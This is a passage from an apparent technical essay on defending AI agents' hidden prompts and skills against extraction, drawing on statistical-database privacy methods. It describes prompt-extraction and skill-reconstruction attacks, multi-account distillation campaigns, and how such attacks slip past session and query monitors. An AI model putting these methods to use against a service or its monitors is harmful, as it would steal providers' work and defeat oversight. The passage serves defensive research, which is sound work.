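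A very narrow agent could also be auditable. Suppose the triage service's only secret is an entropy cutoff between 0 and 1, and customers receive only verdicts. The vendor could track the range of cutoffs consistent with a customer's verdicts and refuse any verdict that would make that range narrower than 0.1. Say a customer has narrowed the range to between 0.5 and 0.625 and sends an alert with an entropy of 0.52. If the cutoff is above 0.52, a verdict would leave a range 0.105 wide, so the service answers. If the cutoff is below 0.52, a verdict would leave a range only 0.02 wide, so the service refuses. The customer can then infer from the refusal that the cutoff is between 0.5 and 0.52, which is the information the vendor was trying to hide.

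A simulatable version would refuse whenever either verdict could leave too narrow a range. This stops the leak, but any alert between 0.5 and 0.625 splits the range into two parts, the smaller at most 0.0625 wide. So from then on the service would have to refuse to judge any of that customer's alerts in this eighth of the scale, which are the borderline ones where a customer most needs the vendor's judgment.

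Filters that compare an agent's draft with its secret text aren't simulatable either, because their decisions depend on the draft and the secret, which the customer can't see. If a report on an ordinary alert goes missing, the customer learns that the draft probably shared wording with the hidden skill. This leak may be small compared with the text itself, but the defence causes it, and a record of released replies would not include it.

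### Extra filters against Daydreaming

Tsai and colleagues tested such a filter and three other protections against Daydreaming, their attack that rebuilds skills from ordinary tasks. The service already had a detector for suspicious requests, an instruction not to disclose the skill, and an output filter for copied text. The researchers added the new protections one at a time and rebuilt all seven skills from scratch for each. The table shows an agent's performance with the rebuilt skills and with no skill.

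| Protection added | Runs that completed the task | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the usual three | 28.6% | 39.5% |
| Rewriting each request, plus a second non-disclosure instruction | 30.8% | 62.1% |
| Blocking replies that share five consecutive words with the skill | 30.8% | 36.7% |
| Protective text added to the system prompt | 40.0% | 70.7% |
| A shorter public description of the skill | 30.8% | 63.8% |
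| *Agent with no skill, for comparison* | 31.4% | 56.6% |

Only one of the four defences, the five-word filter, lowered either measure. It reduced the share of checks passed by 2.8 percentage points but did not lower the other measure. Tsai and colleagues take this as evidence that such defences leave the work path open.

The conclusion is plausible, but this test is poor evidence for it. Even with no added defence, the rebuilt skills did worse on checks than no skill, so there was no stolen benefit for a defence to remove. Three of the defences also appear to have helped the attacker a great deal, and it is hard to believe that shortening the public description would do that. Chance is a better explanation, because the unchanged attack's results varied widely between experiments. A useful test would start with an attack that works and run it several times with and without each defence.

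The study's counts of what each defence did are more informative than the scores. Rewriting requests led the model to refuse eight times, but no filter blocked an input or a result. Rewriting also raised the attacker's cost for the seven skills from $0.22 to $4.68, and the cost of running the service from $78.84 to $100.82. The five-word filter withheld 18 of 179 replies (about 10%). All 18 answered ordinary tasks, so a vendor using it might also withhold finished work from paying customers.

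Tsai and colleagues suggest limiting the precision of outputs and constraining or auditing queries that adapt to earlier results. They did not test either idea.

### Monitors that remember a session

AdvGuard, the session monitor from *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, looks for suspicious behaviour instead of calculating what the answers imply. It first runs each request through a classifier trained to recognise attempts to extract a system prompt. If the request passes, AdvGuard links it to the most similar earlier request in the session, if the two are similar enough. Repeated attempts to reach the same material therefore form clusters. When a cluster has unusually strong links, a neural network uses its structure to classify it as an attack or as a customer refining a question.

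In tests with four families of attack and five kinds of harmless use, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless traffic. Its false-alarm rate on harmless multi-turn conversations was 1.3% to 3.4%. It also caught almost every attack from families left out of its training. Against two attacks that adapted to its refusals, it kept exact copying of the system prompt to 1% or less.

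The false alarms are a bigger problem than they look from these figures, because attacks are rare. If one request in a thousand were part of an attack, a 3.4% false-alarm rate would produce about 34 false alarms for each attack request. A provider might accept that if flagged requests were only reviewed more closely, but AdvGuard blocks them.

AdvGuard never reads the system prompt or the agent's answers, so it would refuse the same requests whatever the prompt said, and its refusals can't reveal the prompt. In this respect it is safer than a filter that reads the prompt.

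All the attacks in these tests sought direct disclosure, so the results don't measure how well AdvGuard handles customers who send only ordinary tasks. Research on copying whole models suggests that such customers would be hard to catch. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) finds that monitors of query patterns detect large numbers of structured queries well but may fail when an attacker imitates normal use.

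### Customers who pool their answers

An auditor also has to decide which accounts' answers to count together. If the triage vendor audits each account separately, two customers can share their verdicts and learn more than either is allowed to. If it treats all its customers as one, a few verdicts to the first customer could use up the allowance for everyone else. AdvGuard's threat model excludes attacks in which accounts cooperate.

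There is evidence that pooling happens on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three had responded publicly when the article appeared. The alleged aim was distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, to copy the model's abilities rather than an agent's instructions. But using many accounts would also defeat an audit that checks each customer separately.

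Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested whether a provider could detect such a campaign from the requests alone. The monitor summarises the topics of each account's requests and compares them with the previous month's traffic. It then looks for a group of accounts that have moved away from normal use in the same direction, and raises an alarm if that group stands out more than groups of ordinary users did in past weeks. Khilar added 50 simulated attacking accounts to real chatbot conversations, fixed the monitor's design, and ran it on 17 weeks of data not used to develop it. The table gives results for the most robust of the three detectors.

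| What the monitored accounts were doing | Weeks with an alarm |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use only | 1.9% |
| Collecting answers to a set of maths problems | 100% |
| The same campaign, partly disguised as ordinary use | 57% |
| The campaign designed to be hardest to detect | 4% |
| Ten accounts running a harmless test of the model | 100% |

Monitors that examined each account separately detected almost none of the campaigns in earlier tests, so combining accounts helps. But the detector responds to coordinated changes of topic, whatever their purpose, and cannot distinguish a company evaluating a model from one copying it. The attacking accounts also made up 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts. At shares of 2.5% or below, which are more realistic for a large provider, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable.

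Khilar also proves a limit that applies to every monitor of this type. Suppose that a group of ordinary users who behave exactly like the attackers appears in a proportion $\pi$ of weeks. A monitor that catches the attackers with probability $\beta$ must raise an alarm about the ordinary group just as often, so its overall false-alarm rate $\alpha$ is at least $\pi\beta$. Therefore

$$\beta \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

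If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the attackers at most 10% of the time. One reported campaign may come close to this case because its individual requests were genuine. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests from real customers in ten days through 5,380 accounts, about six per account per day. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that a provider cannot tell from requests alone whether separate accounts pool their answers, and that seeing which requests a service blocks helps a persistent user.

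Payment details, network addresses and other account records can provide information missing from the requests. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of the full set. This test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and could set the alarm threshold perfectly.

Such a monitor gets fewer clues from a specialised agent's traffic than from a general chatbot's. Every customer of the triage service sends security alerts, so an outsider studying its rules would not stand out by topic. The outsider also might not need a second account, because Daydreaming made so few calls.

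## Does adding noise protect an agent's configuration?

A system that answers every query can't leak anything through refusals, and it can still protect its data through perturbation, which means adding noise to the stored records or to the answers. Slightly wrong totals are often still useful for statistics, but they prevent someone from isolating one person by subtracting one total from another. Whether perturbation helps an agent's provider depends on how much noise is needed and how it affects the answers that customers pay for.

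### Rounding and random samples

The simplest way to add noise is to round the answers. In the imaginary college, the men earn $104,000 in total, and the men plus Dodd earn $119,000. Rounded to the nearest $10,000, these totals become $100,000 and $120,000. A user who subtracts them learns only that Dodd earns between $10,000 and $30,000.

Adam and Wortmann (1989), in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, compare this kind of rounding with two others. Random rounding turns $104,000 into $100,000 with 60% probability and into $110,000 with 40% probability, so answers are right on average. A user who can repeat the query can therefore average the answers to recover the exact total. Controlled rounding adjusts several cells of a table together so that the row and column totals stay correct. They judge rounding ineffective on its own but promising in combination with other methods.

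Denning's random sample queries add noise in a different way, by computing each answer from a random selection of the matching records. If the system keeps each record with probability $p$, the typical relative error in the count for a group of $n$ people is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

When half the records are kept, the error for a group of 100 is 10%. When 15 out of 16 are kept, the error for a group of about 670 is 1%. These errors are small enough for a researcher but too large for a tracker, which finds one person's value from the difference between large totals. Denning ran 50 tracker attacks on simulated databases that kept 15 out of 16 records. The estimated frequency of a one-person group was off by 222% on average in a database of 100 people and by 759% in one of 1,000.

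### The averaging problem

Noise that varies independently from one answer to the next tends to cancel out. If each answer has a typical error of $\sigma$, the average of $m$ answers has a typical error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Averaging a hundred answers therefore cuts the error tenfold. To prevent this, Denning's system chooses the sample from the wording of the query, so a repeated query gets the same noisy answer. But a user can ask for the same number in other ways. The number of women, for example, is the number who are pregnant plus the number who aren't, and also the number under 20 plus the number aged 20 or over. Each version draws on different samples, so the user can average the results.

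Denning calculated how many equivalent queries it takes to pin down a count to within one person. When the system keeps half the records, it takes more than 450 queries for a group of 30 and more than 1,500 for a group of 100. When it keeps 15 out of 16, about 100 queries are enough for the group of 100. Keeping more records therefore gives researchers better statistics but also lets an attacker succeed with fewer queries. Denning thought these numbers were high enough to stop someone working by hand, but warned that a computer might generate the necessary queries. That warning matters more now that anyone can write a script to send 1,500 queries.

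The Australian Bureau of Statistics used a stricter version of fixed noise in TableBuilder, an online tool for making tables from census data. TableBuilder adds a small random number within a fixed range, reports very small counts as zero, and uses the same noise whenever two queries cover the same people, however the user words them. Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, got around this by using queries that covered different people but had the same true answer. Because each query had its own noise, they could again average out the noise.

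When the noise was at most 2 in either direction, 400 queries per value were enough to recover the exact counts for a whole column with more than 100 possible values. The attack also distinguished real zeros from small counts that the algorithm had hidden. For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar ran it on synthetic data rather than the live census, through an interface to TableBuilder's algorithm. They conclude that the soundest defence is to increase the noise as the number of queries grows.

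Noise can also be designed to resist averaging. Adam and Wortmann describe noise with several layers that change at different rates, so successive answers share much of their error. The number of repeated queries an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the variance of the noise grows only linearly. This calculation covers repeated versions of one query, but an attacker can also combine queries about many different groups.

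### How much noise is enough?

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out what such combinations can achieve. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains their results with a database of $n$ people, each with one secret "yes" or "no". The attacker already knows who is in the database and can ask how many people in a chosen group have a "yes". Each answer is off by at most a fraction $\alpha$ of $n$.

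Suppose first that the attacker asks about every possible group, which takes $2^n$ queries, and then picks any set of secrets that fits all the answers. This set is wrong about at most $4\alpha n$ people. A guess with more errors would wrongly mark more than $2\alpha n$ people "no" or more than $2\alpha n$ people "yes". The attacker has asked about exactly that group, and the guess gives a total for it that differs from the true total by more than $2\alpha n$. But both totals must lie within $\alpha n$ of the noisy answer, so they can differ by at most $2\alpha n$. If each answer is off by at most 5% of the database's size, the attacker recovers at least 80% of the secrets.

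That attack is impractical because $2^n$ is more than a million even for 20 people. Dinur and Nissim's more practical attack needs only a number of random queries proportional to $n$, and it finds the solution by linear programming, a standard method for solving large systems of constraints. If each answer is wrong by at most $E$, the number of people it gets wrong is at most a constant times

$$E^2.$$

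This is a small share of the database whenever $E$ is well below $\sqrt{n}$. In a database of 10,000 people, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100, so answers accurate to within 10 people would let an attacker rebuild nearly all of it.

A designer therefore can't combine unlimited queries about arbitrary groups with noise much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. The designer has to accept less accurate answers, limit the number of queries or restrict which groups users can ask about. Noise above that level isn't necessarily safe either. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* says that "preventing reconstruction attacks does not mean preserving privacy." For example, a system could answer every query from one fixed random half of its records, which would stop anyone from rebuilding the other half but might expose everyone in the half it used.

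### Diffix

The theorem's practical importance became clear with Diffix, a commercial product that answered unlimited statistical queries with little error. Its maker, Aircloak, advertised it as compliant with European privacy law. Diffix added a layer of noise for each condition in a query, so an attacker who selected a random group by naming each member would get a very noisy answer. Part of the noise depended on the records the query covered, so rewording a query did not produce completely new noise.

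Aircloak offered prizes for successful attacks, and through this programme Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, got access to real loan records from a Czech bank. They used arithmetic on customers' identification numbers to select random-looking groups with very few conditions, which kept the typical error at about 4. With 3,500 queries about each of four sets of 73 to 142 customers, they correctly worked out whether each of the 455 customers had a loan with a particular status.

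The noise in all four sets was below $\sqrt{n}$, which ranged from about 8.5 to 12. Simulations by Cohen and Nissim suggest that they had sent more queries than necessary. With 100 customers and the same noise, accuracy passed 95% with 1,150 queries and 99% with 2,050. Each calculation took less than four seconds on a laptop. The attack on Diffix relied on knowing the customers' identification numbers, but in another simulation the same technique found 11 of the 12 numbers in use within a range of 100, with no false positives.

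Aircloak then banned arithmetic on columns that identify individuals. According to *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (2020), a second team got around the ban in the next prize programme by using a column of taxi pick-up locations, which did not count as identifying. They worked out how passengers had paid for about 450 rides, with more than 95% accuracy. Aircloak restricted the query language again. *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) describes a separate attack that exploited the noise itself.

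These repairs blocked particular attacks but didn't change the relation between noise and queries that made them possible. According to *Diffix Elm* (2022), a later version doesn't let users specify which people an answer covers, so they lose the control that Denning identified in 1980 as common to all such attacks.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, replaces this cycle of attacks and repairs with a guarantee. Take any two databases, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one person's record. A system $\mathcal{M}$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs $O$,

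$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in O].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, changing one record can make any output at most 10.5% more likely. So if an outsider is weighing two possibilities for that record, seeing the output can shift the odds between them by a factor of at most 1.105. This holds whatever else the outsider knows and however much computing power they have.

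The usual way to protect a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, whose probability falls by a constant factor, set here to $e^{\varepsilon}$, with each step of 1 away from zero. One person can change the count by at most 1, and so can change the probability of any answer by at most that factor, as the definition requires. The typical error (the standard deviation) is $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, or about 14 people when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. An error of that size is negligible in a count of 50,000 but makes a count of 12 useless.

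Each further answer lets the outsider multiply the odds again. If a system gives $k$ answers, each with its own independent noise, the factors multiply to

$$e^{\varepsilon} \times e^{\varepsilon} \times \dots \times e^{\varepsilon} = e^{k\varepsilon}.$$

This property is called composition, and it holds even if the user chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. It lets a provider set a total, known as a privacy budget, and deduct from it with each answer.

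Composition addresses the averaging problem by making the noise grow faster with the number of queries than averaging can remove it. Suppose the total budget is 1. A system that uses it all on one count gives an answer with a typical error of 1.4. If the system expects 100 queries, it can use only 0.01 on each, and the typical error of each answer rises to 141. A user who asks for the same count all 100 times can average the error down to 14, which is ten times the error of a single answer that uses the whole budget.

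Adding noise makes data less accurate, and this has become a political dispute in the United States. Before 1990, according to the privacy blog *Ted is writing things*, the Census Bureau protected small groups by leaving out tables with fewer than five people or households. For the next two decades, it swapped records between households before calculating its statistics. In 2018 the Bureau showed that it could reconstruct individual records from its own published figures, and it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census.

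On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned "noise infusion" in all its data products. The order took effect immediately and without public comment, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). The Bureau can now only publish less detailed statistics or withhold them, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The order's stated aim is to provide "accurate and objective information", as quoted in Ted's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*.

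Both sides can point to harm to small communities. Noise of a fixed size distorts a village's count far more than a state's, but an agency that has to withhold detail also drops villages from its tables first. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that officials conceded at a meeting in August that they could no longer publish some data. According to notes from the meeting, one of them said that small populations are hardest to protect and also suffer most from the methods that protect them. By then the order had indefinitely delayed the American Community Survey, according to *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), a guide from APDU, an association of data users.

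In *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, Johnson and Bowen say that the order moves protection closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau had already found insufficient in simulated attacks. With noise banned, the Bureau must still balance detail against secrecy, but with its older tools.

### Records behind a tool

Differential privacy suits an agent that answers questions about a large customer database. The provider can add noise to the database's totals before the agent receives them. No calculation on a differentially private result can weaken its privacy guarantee, so the guarantee also covers anything the agent writes from those totals. The provider doesn't have to predict how a user might phrase a request or what a reader might infer from a paragraph, the two problems that make auditing an agent so hard.

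Noise can hide one person's tax from the user who subtracts regional tax totals to find it. A total is harder to protect than a count because one very rich person can change it a great deal, so the provider first has to cap each person's contribution. With a cap of $100,000 and $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise has a standard deviation of about $141,000. In a region whose 50,000 taxpayers pay $500 million, that is an error of 0.03%. The difference between two such totals has a typical error of $200,000, which is enough to hide a tax bill of $12,000.

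The budget is harder to manage. If that total of 1 has to cover 100 queries, the typical error of each answer rises to about $14 million, or 2.8% of the region's tax. The provider must also decide whether customers share a budget, which is the same difficulty an auditor has with customers who pool their answers. But if the provider fixes in advance how much of the budget each query uses, a refusal when the budget runs out reveals nothing about the records, because a user could have predicted it.

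The same defence would have helped in the experiment by Millstone and colleagues, where an agent learned parts of masked email addresses from counts of one or two. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, noise of about 14 would have made those counts meaningless.

It is much less suitable when customers want a particular record. When a support agent looks up the fix for a rare fault, its answer has to depend heavily on one document. Under a strict guarantee for each document, the agent would have to answer almost as if that document didn't exist.

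An agent can give a private answer when many documents agree. For example, the provider could divide the documents into 100 groups, have the model answer once from each group, count the votes for each answer and add noise before choosing the winner. Each document is in only one group, so it can change at most one vote. This works well for a short answer, such as which of five departments should handle a complaint. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise in each count is around three votes, so a clear majority nearly always wins.

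Prose uses more of the privacy budget because the model chooses it one token at a time. If each token in a 200-token answer requires a vote, a total budget of 1 allows only 0.005 per token. The noise in each count then has a standard deviation of more than 500 votes, so the provider would need thousands of groups that largely agreed on the next token.

Providers can use the same voting method when a system prompt contains private examples, such as past customer emails that show the model how to reply. Each group of examples goes into a separate copy of the prompt, and the noisy vote protects any one email. But the provider's instructions appear in every copy, so they influence every vote and the noise doesn't hide them.

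### Why a system prompt is different

To protect the instructions themselves, the provider would have to treat the whole system prompt as the protected record. The definition would then cover replacing that prompt with any other, so an agent told to triage security alerts would have to give every possible answer with nearly the same probability as an agent told to write poetry.

The triage service shows how severe this requirement is. Take an alert that should be escalated under one cutoff but not under another, and suppose the service gives the right verdict with probability $a$ whichever cutoff it has. The verdict that is right under one cutoff is wrong under the other, where it appears with probability $1-a$. Differential privacy therefore requires $a \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-a)$, or

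$$a \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the service can be right at most 52.5% of the time. No customer would pay for that.

Even this much noise gives only a weak guarantee over a series of answers. Daydreaming, the attack that rebuilds skills from ordinary tasks, made about 32 calls per skill. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per answer, 32 answers could change the odds between two prompts by a factor of up to

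$$e^{32 \times 0.1} = e^{3.2} \approx 24.5.$$

Under the guarantee, an outsider who initially thinks the two cutoffs are equally likely could become at most 96% sure of one of them. A real attack may be much less accurate. For instance, if each of the service's verdicts were independently correct 52.5% of the time, taking the majority of 32 would identify the right cutoff only about 61% of the time.

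The vendor could keep the total $\varepsilon$ for all 32 answers to 0.1, but the service would then be right at most 50.1% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, it would need an $\varepsilon$ of at least 2.9 for each answer. Over 32 answers that adds up to 94, and a guarantee that the odds will change by a factor of at most $e^{94}$ is worthless.

A regional tax total hardly depends on any one taxpayer, so noise can hide a taxpayer while leaving the total nearly intact. But customers want a verdict that depends on the vendor's rules, so noise that hides those rules also makes the verdict less useful. Protecting one rule at a time instead of the whole prompt runs into the same limit on any alert whose verdict a single rule could reverse.

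A vendor might do better to add noise to the cutoff once and use the altered cutoff for every alert. More verdicts would then reveal more about the altered cutoff but nothing further about the original, so composition would no longer be a problem. Adam and Wortmann describe a similar method for databases, in which each record keeps the same noise permanently.

Full protection would still be impossible. If the cutoff can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, making all its possible values hard to distinguish at $\varepsilon = 1$ takes noise with a standard deviation of 1.4, which is wider than the scale itself. The vendor could hide only differences of up to 0.05, which takes noise with a standard deviation of about 0.07. But the service would then consistently misjudge alerts between the real cutoff and the altered one, and a rival who copied the altered cutoff would have a substitute that worked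 as well as the service on sale. Giving each customer a different cutoff would make averaging possible again, because 100 customers who pooled their estimates could cut the error tenfold.

### Randomness in the model's answers

Language models already answer with some randomness, but this doesn't necessarily protect their prompts. Zhang and colleagues report that output2prompt reconstructed user prompts better at a temperature of 1.5 than at 1, with cosine similarities of 96.7 and 94.7 respectively. This is probably because more varied answers reveal more about the prompt.

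Zhang and colleagues trained their inverter on outputs at 1.5. If they used the same inverter for both tests, the mismatch may explain part of the drop at 1. They did not repeat the comparison on system prompts.

Temperature differs from calibrated noise because the prompt shapes the distribution from which the model samples. A model with raw scores $z_i$ for each token chooses token $i$ at temperature $T$ with probability

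$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose that replacing the prompt changes each score by at most $\Delta$. The top of the fraction then changes by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/T}$, and so does the bottom, which makes each token differentially private with

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2\Delta}{T}.$$

Raising the temperature improves this guarantee, but it starts out far too weak to be useful. If $\Delta$ were 5, $\varepsilon$ would be 10 per token at a temperature of 1 and 6.7 at 1.5. For an answer of 200 tokens, the total at 1.5 would be more than 1,300. Reducing the total to 1 would require a temperature of 2,000, at which the model would pick words almost uniformly from its vocabulary.

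## What is gained by revealing less in the first place?

A provider can also protect its configuration by deciding what to leave out of its answers before any customer sends a request. Statistical agencies do this when they publish tables. Everyone receives the same tables, so users gain nothing by pooling them, and the agency has no later queries to refuse. An agent's provider has less control because its customers choose the inputs.

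### Tables fixed in advance

Denning and Schlörer use an example table that counts 165 people by two attributes, A and B.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 | b5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 5 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 26 |
| a2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 23 | 40 |
| a3 | 13 | 18 | 2 | 27 | 4 | 64 |
| a4 | 9 | 0 | 17 | 3 | 6 | 35 |
| Total | 28 | 25 | 41 | 38 | 33 | 165 |

Only one person is in both a2 and b4, so the agency wants to hide that cell. Blanking it out alone is useless, because a reader can subtract the rest of the column from its total: 38 − 7 − 27 − 3 = 1. Cell suppression therefore removes some harmless cells as well. Suppose the agency also blanks out the 8 next to the hidden cell, and the 17 and 3 in the bottom row. If $t$ is the hidden count, the totals imply that the other three blanks are

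$$9 - t, \qquad 16 + t, \qquad 4 - t.$$

The reader can't calculate $t$ exactly, but no count can be negative, so $t$ must be between 0 and 4. A reader who also knows that the agency suppresses cells only to protect a count of exactly one can narrow $t$ to 1 or 3, because one of the four blanks must then be 1. The agency's choice of what to withhold depends on the data, so it can leak information just as an auditor's refusal can.

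Grouping merges categories instead. If the agency combines b4 and b5, the count for a2 becomes 24 and no longer singles anyone out. The agency has to fix the groupings in advance, because a user who could choose any grouping could subtract one count from another. Partitioning is stricter. The agency divides everyone into one set of groups, none with a single member, and publishes totals only for whole groups. It then can't publish separate totals for b4 and b5, even though those totals, 38 and 33, reveal nothing about any individual.

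An agency can also restrict whole tables, for example by allowing a table only if it averages at least $k$ people per cell. Denning and Schlörer apply this rule with $k = 10$ to a database with four attributes, which have 4, 5, 8 and 2 possible values. The rule permits eight of the 16 possible tables. The table above averages 8.25 people per cell, so the rule would withhold all 20 of its counts. But the rule needs almost no computation, whereas working out which cells to suppress takes a lot of computation, and the results go out of date when the records change.

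### Withholding traces

For agents, the closest equivalent is a fixed decision about how much of the work customers can see. Tsai and colleagues measured how this decision affects the Daydreaming attack. They used the same series of tasks on Claude Opus 5 and changed only what the attack could see. The table shows how much of the original skills' benefit the attack recovered.

| What the attack saw | Benefit recovered, completed runs | Benefit recovered, checks passed |
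|---|---|---|
| Final messages and files | 27.3% | 71.6% |
| Traces as well | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| Traces, the rest of the agent and a run without the skill | 73.1% | 86.0% |

The gain in completed runs is probably real. In three experiments without traces, the standard attack recovered about −9%, 27% and 51% of this benefit, so 80% is well above that range. The gain in checks is less certain, because one of those experiments already reached 79%. The comparison may also understate the value of traces, since the attack couldn't use them to choose new tasks.

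Also having access to the rest of the agent and a run without the skill didn't help further. Hiding the model and the orchestration software may therefore do little to protect the skill if the vendor already shows traces. Withholding the traces hides the tool calls and their arguments, but an outsider can still learn a good deal from the finished work.

Customers can no longer check that work. If the triage service reports no beaconing, a customer without a trace can't tell whether the agent looked for it or how long a period of traffic it examined.

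### Redacting traces

Providers can instead show an edited trace. In RedAct, a system built by Xu and colleagues, a language model first reads the skill and lists what needs protection, such as formulas, thresholds and unusual choices of tool. A person removes duplicates from the list. When a step reveals a listed item, another language model rewrites the step in more general terms. It keeps the final output, the evidence of tool use and the order of events. A redacted triage trace might show that the agent tested for beaconing and found two cases, but not which time window it used.

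Xu and colleagues tested this on 75 tasks with six models. Agents that learned from unedited traces gained 44.7% to 67.1% of the original skills' benefit. Agents that learned from redacted traces did slightly worse on average than agents with no skill. In a test with Claude Opus 4.6, agents that extracted skills from traces kept 51.6% of the benefit when the model rewriting the traces didn't have the list of protected items, and none when it did.

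The protection was incomplete. About 29% of the listed items remained in the redacted traces, and agents gained more when they could consult more traces. With eight redacted traces, Opus 4.6 completed 52.5% of runs, compared with 49.8% with no skill and 64.0% with the original skills, so the redacted traces gave about a fifth of the benefit of the original skills. Xu and colleagues used existing methods for learning from traces, so the results don't show how RedAct would perform against an attack designed to get around it.

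Redacted traces kept 91.0% to 96.6% of the details that Xu and colleagues counted as audit evidence, including final answers, tool names and required output fields. The test measured whether the details survived, not whether a customer could use them to find a mistake. An auditor could confirm that the triage agent had applied a threshold, but not that the threshold was sensible.

RedAct can also add harmless habits to a trace, such as a fixed action at the start of a task, so the owner can later recognise a model trained on it. The two simplest habits identified such models in 93.6% to 100% of runs, with false alarms in at most 1.9%. Habits tied to particular events, such as an error message, identified them in only 16% to 32%. These watermarks help an owner detect copying but don't prevent it, and Xu and colleagues caution against treating them as proof of ownership.

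### Coarser answers and fixed menus

Even without a trace, a vendor can decide how much detail to put in each answer. The triage service could return a risk score from 0 to 100 (at most 6.7 bits of information), one of three severity levels (at most 1.6 bits), or only a decision on whether to escalate (at most 1 bit). With about a million equally likely configurations and a 10% chance of error, Fano's inequality implies that an outsider needs at least 3 scores, 11 severity levels or 17 escalation decisions to identify the configuration. The coarsest answers therefore make the outsider's task harder, but 17 is still fewer than the roughly 30 calls that Daydreaming made per skill.

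Removing the score also doesn't prevent a binary search for a cutoff, which needs only the decision to escalate or not. Honest customers would miss the score more than attackers would, because a security team with fifty escalated alerts needs some way to decide which to investigate first.

The vendor could instead coarsen its measurements, for example by rounding port entropy to the nearest whole number before applying its rule. Nobody could then locate the cutoff more precisely than that. But as with merged categories in a table, the vendor protects the finer detail only by no longer using it in its verdicts. A rival could therefore copy the service without that detail, and the service would have to treat entropies of 5.6 and 6.4 alike, even if the difference mattered.

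A service can reveal less by accepting only a fixed set of requests. *PromptKeeper* (2024) points out that ordinary questions about what an assistant does can reveal its system prompt, because the prompt usually describes the assistant's role and limits. The output2prompt experiments relied on such questions. A triage service that accepts only alerts in a fixed format would rule them out, but customers could no longer ask why the agent had escalated something.

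The menu controls the form of a request but not its content, so an outsider can still choose revealing alerts. In the ToolSiphon experiments on copying data from agents' tools, strict argument types gave only slight protection. The triage vendor would have to choose the alerts as well to get the full protection of a published table, but a customer with a new alert would have no use for verdicts on old ones.

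Fixed replies suit some simpler services. A help desk agent that can only choose from fifty approved replies can't reveal its prompt's wording unless one of the replies contains it. But its choices still depend on hidden rules, so a customer could learn which complaints lead to a refund.

### Moving secrets to a server

A provider can limit the damage from a leaked prompt by storing some secrets where the model never reads them. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of how to extract system prompts, concludes that current technology can't keep them secret. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 14,904 custom GPTs that found 92.2% vulnerable to extraction. The paper also notes that a leaked prompt may be harmless in itself, and that its value to an attacker lies in any privileged information it contains.

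Passwords and permission checks are the easiest things to move out of the agent. When an agent needs a customer's record, it can call a tool on the provider's server, which supplies the database password and checks whether the logged-in user may see the record. An attacker can't get the model to disclose a password it never received. Persuading the model to request someone else's record also fails, provided the server checks the user's permissions and not the agent's. The data-analysis agents that Wang and colleagues tested often used a shared account with too much access, and this design would fix that. It wouldn't stop a user from subtracting one permitted total from another to work out a figure they aren't allowed to see.

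Tsai and colleagues also discuss moving a skill's rules into the provider's own code, behind an interface that accepts only a few types of input. The triage agent would send an alert's measurements to a program and receive a verdict without reading the threshold table, so no request could make the agent recite the table. A trace would also reveal less, because the program would set the time window for the beaconing test and the agent would no longer need to include it in a tool call.

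The verdicts would still depend on the table. Tsai and colleagues warn that outsiders may be able to work out the rules if they can adjust their queries in response to earlier answers and the program answers precisely and consistently. Moving a cutoff into code could even make it easier to find, because an outsider would only have to send each alert once instead of repeating it to allow for a model's occasional mistakes. The vendor can hardly avoid this, because customers also want consistent verdicts.

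Some rules are hard to turn into code. An instruction to ignore traffic that looks like a scheduled backup relies on the model's judgement, and to replace it with code, a programmer would have to specify what such traffic looks like. Tsai and colleagues add that hiding more of the logic can make a service harder to debug and audit.

### Obfuscated prompts

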